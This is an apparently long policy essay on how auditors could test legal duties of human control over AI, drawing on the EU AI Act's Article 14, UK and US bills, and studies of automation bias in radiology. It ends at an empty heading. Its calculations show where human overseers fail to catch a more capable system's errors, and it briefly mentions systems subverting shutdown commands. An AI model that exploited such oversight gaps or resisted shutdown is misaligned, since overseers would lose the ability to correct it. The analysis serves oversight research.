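# Auditing a Legal Duty of Human Control When AI Outperforms Its Overseers

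## What a duty of human control asks of an auditor

A duty of human control is a legal requirement that people keep the ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already contains one, and politicians in Britain and the United States proposed several more during 2026. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails.

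The wording of the duty so far comes from the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It proposes that AI should do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI is a force for good, useful to science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

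These are aims, and nobody could audit a company against them as they stand. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until then, it is unsettled whether an insurer breaches a duty of human control if it uses an AI system that judges claims better than the staff who check its work. The answer depends on what "control" means, and the proposals of 2026 give it at least three meanings.

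### Three readings of the duty

A duty of human control can mean a ceiling on capability, so that people stay in control because nobody may build a machine that outdoes them. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill of this kind on 23 September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

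An auditor working under that law would compare the system with people, task by task, and then decide what counts as "broad", but would hardly need to look at the overseers (the people whose job is to check the system). The law's wording about easy modification makes the auditor's work harder, because a test of what a system does today is weak evidence of what it might do after a little further training.

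The Compact's first guardrail has a different logic. It lets a system be as capable as its makers like, provided that people can notice trouble and step in. This retained power depends on both the people and the machine. Some bills cover only the ability to step in. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), covers the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems.

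The strictest meaning for an overseer is human approval of each decision, which appears mainly in bills about weapons. Gizmodo reported in June 2026 that Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say on any course of action an autonomous weapon takes. The military would also have to keep detailed records of how it made decisions and selected targets, which would help an auditor. A looser bill from the following month would forbid intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a commander who supervises a weapon and could call it off might satisfy the bill without approving any individual strike.

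Approval is easy to verify, but it is also easy to fake, or at least to give without proper review. If one claims handler at the insurer approves 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets about 14 seconds. The log will still hold an accurate record of human approval for every decision.

Little is public about Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), writing on 29 September in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, had not seen the bill and relied on CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna had shared. On that account, the bill would ban models that improve themselves recursively, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban resembles a ceiling, but it applies to a kind of activity, whatever the system's level of skill, and it would end once federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. Most of the rest concerns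 the retained power: standards for kill switches, criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards or logging, and independent auditors who would sit inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, which is very different from having a person approve each decision. The bill therefore belongs mostly with the retained power, unless its text shows otherwise.

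If the rule were that no machine may ever surpass people at anything, IBM's Deep Blue would have broken it in 1997 by beating the world chess champion. (The Sanders-Casar bill would not cover a chess program, since its definition requires breadth or the power to disempower humanity.) Under the retained-power reading, the program's skill does not by itself breach the duty, because people can still turn it off. People can also lose control of a program that does not outperform them. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short program whose only skill was copying itself, spread to thousands of computers before their owners could stop it.

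Still, the chess example is reassuring only up to a point. A spectator can switch the program off at any moment, but can't tell a brilliant move from a blunder, and so doesn't know when to do it. The guardrail requires an overseer both to "tell" and to "step in", and the skill gap (how much better the system is than its overseer at the task) mainly makes it harder to "tell".

### Four questions about the power to step in

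In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, 2026), Arthur Sidney argues that a human "in the loop" does not establish meaningful control. A responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the particular function, have the practical and technical means to intervene, and keep all three as systems and suppliers change. Sidney calls the gradual shift of practical decision power to AI systems or outside providers, without anyone having decided to give it up, "authority drift."

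These conditions are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them from an organisation chart and a few contracts. But an overseer could meet them all, with full information, full authority and a working switch, and still be in the position of the chess spectator. When an audit covers a system that outperforms its overseer, it helps to ask four separate questions about the power the overseer retains.

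To determine whether overseers can detect errors, an auditor needs both their catch rate and their false-alarm rate. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they flag as wrong. The catch rate alone is not enough because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate without distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones.

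An auditor also needs to ask whether overseers can understand the system's work, which is separate from whether they can detect its errors. One claims handler may spot that a payout of minus £400 is wrong without knowing how the system arrived at it, while another may understand the method but miss the error at the end of a long shift. Understanding matters most in new situations, because an overseer who only recognises familiar mistakes has no basis for judging an unfamiliar one.

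*Can they override correctly?* Overriding the system, by rejecting or changing its output, can make the result worse. In a hypothetical example, an overseer flags 80% of the system's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones. She replaces every flagged output with her own answer, which is right 80% of the time. If the system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong, she flags 80 of the wrong ones and corrects 64. She also flags 90 of the 900 correct ones and replaces 18 of them with wrong answers. Errors fall from 100 to 54, so she improves the results even though the system, at 90%, is right more often than she is.

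Now the developer releases a better version, with only 10 errors in 1,000. The overseer is exactly as good as before. She flags 8 of the 10 and repairs about 6, but she also flags 99 of the 990 correct outputs and spoils about 20. Errors go up from 10 to about 23. In general, replacing the flagged outputs helps only while

*e* × *c* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (1 − *a*)

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the overseer's catch rate, *f* her false-alarm rate and *a* the accuracy of her replacements. With the figures above the break-even point is an error rate of about 3%. The sum is crude. Real overseers do worse on hard cases than on easy ones, and a cautious firm would send a flagged output to a second reviewer before replacing it. Nor does it count how bad each error is, and one catastrophe avoided may be worth a good many spoiled claims. But it does mean that an auditor can't carry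 last year's finding about an overseer over to this year's system, even if the overseer hasn't changed at all.

*Can they stop the system?* The skill gap matters least for this question, as long as the system does not resist. The auditor wants to know who may give the order, how long it takes to work, whether it reaches every running copy, and what harm or disruption stopping the system would cause. An insurer can manage without automatic claims for a day, but a hospital may be unable to switch anything off safely during a night shift, even if the manual includes a shutdown procedure. Some lawmakers already take the possibility of resistance seriously. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency remove dangerous capabilities, including "subverting shutdown commands".

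Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects both detection and override. It isn't just laziness. If a system is right 99 times in 100, accepting its answer is usually sensible, and constant suspicion is tiring and rarely finds an error. This makes the bias hard to diagnose. Suppose the claims log shows that a handler accepted 99% of the outputs of a system that is right 99% of the time. She may have caught every error, or she may have caught none and rejected ten good outputs in every thousand. The acceptance rate is the same either way, so only someone who knows which outputs were wrong can tell the two cases apart.

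### What an audit is

In an audit, someone independent of the party being examined checks whether a claim holds up against stated criteria. A familiar example is the audit of company accounts. The directors claim that the accounts give a fair picture, and accounting standards supply the criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, largely from samples, and issues an audit opinion, which is a formal conclusion with its basis and limits. Auditors of accounts offer "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty.

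"Claims handlers catch at least 80% of wrong decisions above £5,000, with false alarms below 10%" is a much better claim to audit than "Humans are in control of this system", which has no criteria. An auditor could use four kinds of evidence to test the first claim.

Documents such as policies, training records, job descriptions and logs of who overrode what are the easiest evidence to collect. They are good evidence that a procedure exists and that somebody has the authority to use it. Interviews add what the documents leave out, such as whether a handler must fill in a long form to reject an output but can accept it with one click. But people can be honestly mistaken, and an overseer's confidence that she can spot errors is a poor substitute for measuring how well she does it.

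An auditor can test human control by giving overseers some outputs already known to be wrong and counting how many they flag, or by ordering a shutdown without warning and timing it. Tests can cover situations that have never come up in practice, but people may behave differently when they suspect a test, and the planted mistakes may not resemble the system's real ones. Outcomes, the last kind of evidence, show what happened in actual use, such as claims that customers later won on appeal or payments the insurer had to claw back, but they arrive late. A year with few problems may also reflect good oversight, a good system or luck.

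All four depend on access, and British law gives auditors of frontier AI little of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in the British rules, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a power to stop. Khanna's resident auditors would have much more access, but even full access would leave one problem unsolved.

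### Whether anyone knows the right answer

An auditor can measure catch rates, false-alarm rates and rightful overrides only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. The auditor can score both the system and the overseer against the correct answers, usually called ground truth. What an audit can establish depends heavily on when the ground truth becomes available, and to whom.

Overseers can sometimes have control now, even over a system that outperforms them. For example, a waiter's tablet adds up a restaurant bill faster and more reliably than a diner can, but this skill gap does little harm because a diner who doubts the total can easily add it again. An auditor can already check as many bills as time allows and compute every rate exactly for those bills.

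In other cases the ground truth comes later. After a bank's system recommends a loan, the borrower repays or doesn't over the next few years, and the auditor can then score the recommendation. But the results describe the system and the loan officers of some years ago, and the bank may have replaced both since. The results also cover only the loans the bank granted. Nobody finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the auditor can't tell which refusals were mistakes.

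Sometimes the overseer never learns whether the AI's work was right. Suppose a shopkeeper who reads no Japanese has an AI system write to a supplier in Osaka. The letter would look fine to the shopkeeper even if it contained an insult or the wrong delivery date, and a polite reply would prove little. The shopkeeper has full authority over the letter and can decline to send it, but has no basis for doing so.

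An auditor can solve the shopkeeper's problem by hiring someone who reads Japanese. Audits ordinarily deal with a weak overseer this way, by bringing in a stronger one and treating that person's judgement as the ground truth. The central difficulty with a duty of human control is that, for some work, there may soon be no stronger overseer to hire. If a system outperforms every available expert, and its work cannot be checked quickly or settled by a later outcome, the auditor is in the same position as the shopkeeper. The auditor can still review documents, conduct interviews and run shutdown drills, but cannot measure the share of errors the overseer catches in the system's real work, because nobody knows which errors the system made.

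De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of AISI, the British government's AI testing body, gave their view on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham based his warning the next day on the letter. In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

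This means that evidence is missing, not that the techniques will fail. But an auditor needs evidence to support an opinion, and the pace of AI progress makes the problem worse. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months. At five months per doubling, the newest systems at the end of a year could handle tasks more than five times as long as those at its start. Cyber tasks are only one domain, and length is only a rough measure of difficulty. Even so, an annual audit, which is normal for company accounts, looks slow compared with that rate of change.

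Researchers in scalable oversight are developing methods to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable system. They hope to make checking work easier than doing it. The shopkeeper might ask a second AI system to translate the letter back into English, or have two systems argue over whether it contains a mistake and judge the argument without reading any Japanese. But an experimenter also needs an answer key to tell whether such a method works. Experiments therefore tend to use tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the overseer, so it remains unclear how well the methods would work on tasks that have no answer key.

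## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human control of AI systems in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act calls these systems "high-risk" and divides the duty of control between two parties. The provider, usually the developer, must build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to do so. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

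Neither of them has to comply yet. The duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were running late.

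Article 14 does not apply before December 2027, so until then an auditor can rehearse an audit but can't find anyone in breach. Older systems may be exempt or have longer to comply. If a private bank installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 will never apply to that system. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where existing safety law for products such as medical devices protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 14.

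### Five abilities and a second reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Points (a) to (e) of paragraph 4 list what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The auditor has to decide how much oversight is enough, which will differ between a system that sorts CVs and one that doses insulin.

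Under point (a), overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and "unexpected performance". The bank's auditor can read the manual, attend the training, quiz the loan officers and look at the alerts on their screens. But these checks cover only limitations that the provider knew about when it wrote the manual. If a change in tax law makes the system misjudge self-employed applicants, good quiz results are little evidence that anyone would notice. And if the system judges loans better than the officers do, a surprising credit score may be a malfunction or may reflect something the officer missed, and the officer may have no way to tell which.

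Point (b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. An auditor can check for a training slide or an on-screen warning, but a loan officer who defines the term correctly in an interview may still accept every score that afternoon. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether the law should mandate awareness at all, when it could regulate the risk of bias directly. They argue that the Act's focus on providers deals poorly with bias caused by the system's design and by the setting in which people use it. In lending, for example, the bank, rather than the software provider, decides how many files an officer must clear in a morning.

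Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce, because a wrong decision doesn't prove that awareness was missing. Careful people make mistakes, and a person who knows about the bias may still rely on the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on the bias. That would help, but awareness would still work better as a training requirement than as a performance standard. For a performance standard, a regulator could measure how often the system's wrong advice leads officers into errors they would not have made alone, as researchers have done with doctors.

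Correct interpretation of the output, point (c), is relatively easy to test because the provider decides what a score means. An auditor can show the officers a score of 70 and ask whether it means a 70% chance of repayment or a better rank than 70% of applicants. But an officer can know what the score means without knowing whether it is right for a particular applicant. An explanation on the screen may not help much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, concludes that explanations and transparency do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

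Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system (d). The auditor can log in as a loan officer, reject a score and see whether the rejection goes through. The power to override also matters for classification. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. The login test doesn't show whether officers override scores when they should, or whether they dare to. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

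Under point (e), overseers need a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". An auditor can test this by pressing the button. A safe state is easy to define for credit scoring, where applications can wait. It is much harder for an insulin pump, because a patient who gets no insulin is also in danger, so someone has to decide in advance what the pump should do after a halt. A successful test shows that the button worked that day, but not that the overseer would know when to press it.

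Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. No other part of the article requires human approval of each decision. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

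An auditor can check that there are two signatures, that both signatories had the right training, and that the second reviewer couldn't see the first one's verdict, but these checks don't establish that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the figure could be as high as 20%. A system that searches millions of faces for the closest match tends to produce false matches between people who look alike, so the higher figure is plausible. A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example, they found a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take responsibility.

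### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately.

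Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". An auditor can verify much of this from staff files, rotas and emails, but "necessary" is hard to audit because the Act sets no level of competence. If it means enough competence to recognise the system's mistakes, then nobody may have it when the system outperforms every available expert. In July the EU also softened a separate duty on companies to encourage AI literacy, or general knowledge of AI, among their staff. Companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". That change does not lower the standard for overseers under Article 26, but it does not help the auditor determine what the standard is.

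The duty to suspend begins when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, so a bank whose officers never notice a problem will rarely have to suspend anything.

The six-month minimum for logs is also short. An employer may need a year to discover that a hiring system recommended the wrong person, and by then it may have lawfully deleted the record. Banks, by contrast, keep these logs with the documentation that financial law requires. They also satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following financial law's rules on internal governance, so a bank's auditor would have to look for the criteria in those rules.

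### Checklists and experiments

How, then, should anyone test compliance? Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range with a checklist at one end and an experiment at the other. Their sample checklist items follow Article 14 closely:

- Someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much.
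- The overseer has had enough training to understand what the system can and can't do.
- There is a stop button with which the overseer can intervene.

A checklist like this is cheap, and a small company could manage it without hiring anyone. But a company can pass even if its overseers prevent no harm. Adding more items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, doesn't solve the problem, because they still don't show whether the overseer catches errors.

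In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. This would measure whether people can oversee the system effectively, which is the purpose of the law. But it requires expertise in human-subject studies, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Comparing several ways of explaining outputs may take several studies. It is also unclear when to repeat the experiment, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Repeating it after a large update seems necessary, because the same overseer can improve the results of one version and worsen those of the next.

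Langer and colleagues suggest that the auditor start with a checklist and move on to an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But checklists tend to give clear results, since an item such as a stop button is either present or absent. A company could therefore pass every item and never reach the experiment, even if its overseers were ineffective. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on the stakes and the size of the skill gap between the AI and its overseers.

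Their position paper reports no experiment and gives no figures for either cost. But its warning about vague standards is convincing. If nobody defines effective oversight, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best one possible. Experiments don't remove this problem entirely. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so the experimenter must choose one before counting errors.

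Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but regulators and clients can observe only procedure, such as who got the job and what training they had. Bauer would rely on contracts instead, because a provider that promises to pay if its human fallback fails gives clients information that a training certificate doesn't. Such promises could be useful, but the premise that only procedure is observable is too strong, since experiments can measure capability, at least on tasks where somebody knows the right answer.

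### Performance or procedure in the official guidance

Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends in its non-binding human oversight guideline (AESIA, 2025) that systems have a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test the people who will use the system. In one of its examples, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose on the basis of abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. The mode works only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could hurt a patient.

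This is a test of performance, but the guideline sets no pass mark. It also lists 32 items of documentation that providers and deployers could prepare. The only item on forced errors is the manuals that describe the function. The list doesn't include a record of how many errors the doctors caught, so a hospital could have the mode and a complete set of manuals but no record that its doctors missed half the wrong doses.

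Some of AESIA's other advice would produce better evidence. Its guideline recommends that the system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision, so an auditor can find every override and, where outcomes become known, judge whether it was correct. The guideline is less helpful on how to handle a large volume of decisions. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, however many there are, but it concedes that the volume often makes this impossible.

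Technical standards could matter more than any guideline. Once the EU has referenced a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. If the standard for human oversight requires only procedures, a company with the right procedures will be presumed to comply even if its overseers fail to catch any of the AI's errors.

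That standard is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of Part 3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. AESIA's guideline still refers to an older plan that put human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards bodies in charge, and Part 1 of their draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is titled only "Logging".

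The summary of Part 3 in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions "requirements" as well as guidance, but doesn't specify whether these set a minimum catch rate or merely require that training take place. According to the summary, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. This limits the standard because the overseers often work for someone else, such as a bank whose night shift the software company can't manage.

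The drafters are also in a hurry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, the first edition may still lack a performance test, even if a commenter pointed out the omission in September.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment until 16 February 2026. According to its scope statement, it applies to all types of organisation and extends an earlier specification on the controllability of AI systems. An auditor could borrow criteria from this guidance, but a company that ignored them would not break the AI Act by doing so. The European Commission has yet to publish its own advice on Article 14. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk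 AI general principles* (2026) deal only with which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to later guidelines.

### What makes oversight effective

Since the official documents don't yet define effective oversight in a measurable way, an auditor may look to researchers for a definition. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions that an overseer must meet:

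- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or the effects it has.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system and the situation to judge whether to intervene.
- **Self-control:** she can act on her own judgement, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or distracted.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job of reducing risk, and isn't just trying to clear the queue by five o'clock.

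Most of Article 14(4) fits these conditions quite well. The powers to override and stop the system give overseers causal power. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are parts of epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias helps a little with self-control. Article 14(4) does not cover overseers' intentions, but an auditor could learn something about them from how overseers' bonuses are set.

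A skill gap mainly reduces epistemic access. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available to the overseer, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. The chess spectator fails at interpretation, since she sees every piece but can't understand the position. For the same reason, a company can't close a skill gap just by adding another dashboard. It may do better to have people review patterns of outcomes instead of single decisions. A loan officer who can't judge a single score might still see from two years of defaults that the system treats one group of applicants badly.

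An overseer keeps causal power, the ability to change what the system does, even when the system is more skilled, provided that it doesn't resist. Her self-control and intentions weaken more slowly. An officer who has overruled the system ten times and been wrong nine times will reasonably stop overruling it, and after a few months she may see her review as a formality.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone.

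When the system improves, an overseer may meet one level but fail another. In the earlier calculation, the overseer still detected most of the better system's errors, but she also changed so many correct outputs to wrong ones that there was no synergy. Handover can still work when the system is far more skilled than the person, as long as the failure is obvious and the person can do the work tolerably well. A doctor can take over from an insulin system with a blank screen, but she may not realise that she needs to take over from one that gives wrong outputs with high confidence.

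Article 14 does not mention these levels. Its references to detecting anomalies and overriding outputs suggest that error detection is the minimum, and the text does not clearly require synergy. Still, an overseer who adds more errors than she removes does not seem to "minimise" risks. An audit opinion should at least state which level it covers, because "human oversight is effective" could mean any of them.

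### Whether the duty protects anyone

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, whereas the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Having a person involved then makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so a government agency can adopt it without addressing its faults. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the official overseeing the algorithm. On this argument, an oversight rule that fails to protect people is worse than no rule.

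Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The argument is strong against a law that relies on little besides a human reviewer, but weaker against the AI Act, which also sets requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, and treats oversight as a guard against the risks that remain. People are also better at some kinds of checking than others, and can easily check a restaurant bill, for example. The proposal suits governments better than banks, because banks have no voters to consult.

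Green's alternative also requires the expensive experiments, since an agency would need them to produce its evidence. But the agency would need them before adopting the system, so missing evidence would count against using it. That is an advantage when nobody can measure how well the overseers perform, because an auditor's inconclusive finding would give the agency a reason to wait.

Defenders of the duty can reply that it was never meant only to catch errors. AESIA's guideline holds that people bear final responsibility for an AI system's actions, and that control can't be transferred entirely to a machine. On this view, an applicant whose loan the bank refuses should be able to get an answer from someone with the authority to change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the system, because the decision is for people to make. An auditor can check much of this by finding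 out who is responsible, whether applicants can reach that person, and whether she has ever reversed a refusal.

The reply is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but the skill gap partly undermines it. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If the skill gap removes her epistemic access, it also weakens the case for holding her responsible. The bank can still name her on the form and still owe the applicant an answer. But it can't fairly blame her for an error she had no means of seeing, so the responsibility has to pass to whoever decided to use the system.

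## Doctors reading images with AI

Medicine has the best measurements of experts overseeing a capable AI system, because doctors usually learn the right answer eventually. If a radiologist finds a mammogram (a breast X-ray) suspicious, a biopsy shows whether the woman has cancer. If the radiologist clears it, two or three years without a diagnosis nearly confirm that she didn't have cancer. Researchers can therefore collect old images with known outcomes and compare how well doctors read them with and without AI.

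In the standard experiment, doctors judge some cases alone and some with AI advice. Most of the advice is correct, but some is wrong, and nobody tells the doctors which. The researchers either write the wrong advice themselves or pick cases that a real system got wrong. The fall in doctors' accuracy when the advice is wrong measures automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias.

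How much wrong AI advice lowers a doctor's accuracy depends on the comparison. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Her accuracy with wrong advice is 25 points lower than when she works alone, but 40 points lower than with correct advice. The extra 15 points are the improvement that correct advice would have given her. A study that never tests doctors alone can measure only the 40-point difference.

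This imaginary doctor would do better with the AI than without it as long as the AI's advice was wrong less than 37.5% of the time, so a doctor can have a strong automation bias and still get better results overall.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

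On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when they used the AI. But on the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Practice may also have helped, since everyone read without AI first, but it can't explain why they found fewer cancers.

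In this study, missing marks did more harm than wrong ones. An overseer can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but she has no specific spot to check when the AI leaves an image unmarked. An auditor who looked only at how radiologists respond to the AI's marks would miss the cases in which they did worst.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The adjusted difference was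 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases could be about 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the second group getting less useful help. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

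Experience gives doctors some protection against AI errors, at least false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Among scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable on their own but only 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for the most experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

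Older research found the same pattern, except that wrong suggestions also made the experts less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

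The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but weak evidence of how often it happens. The system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and no hospital would knowingly buy one that inaccurate. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

Another 2023 study, by Wang and colleagues, was a randomised crossover in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI assistance. Bauer cites its finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show whether AI assistance raised or lowered the total. If an AI system cut a clinic's errors from 100 to 40, and 18 of the 40 came from trusting it too much, automation bias would account for 45% of the remaining errors, but patients would still be far better off.

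### Harm per case and harm per error

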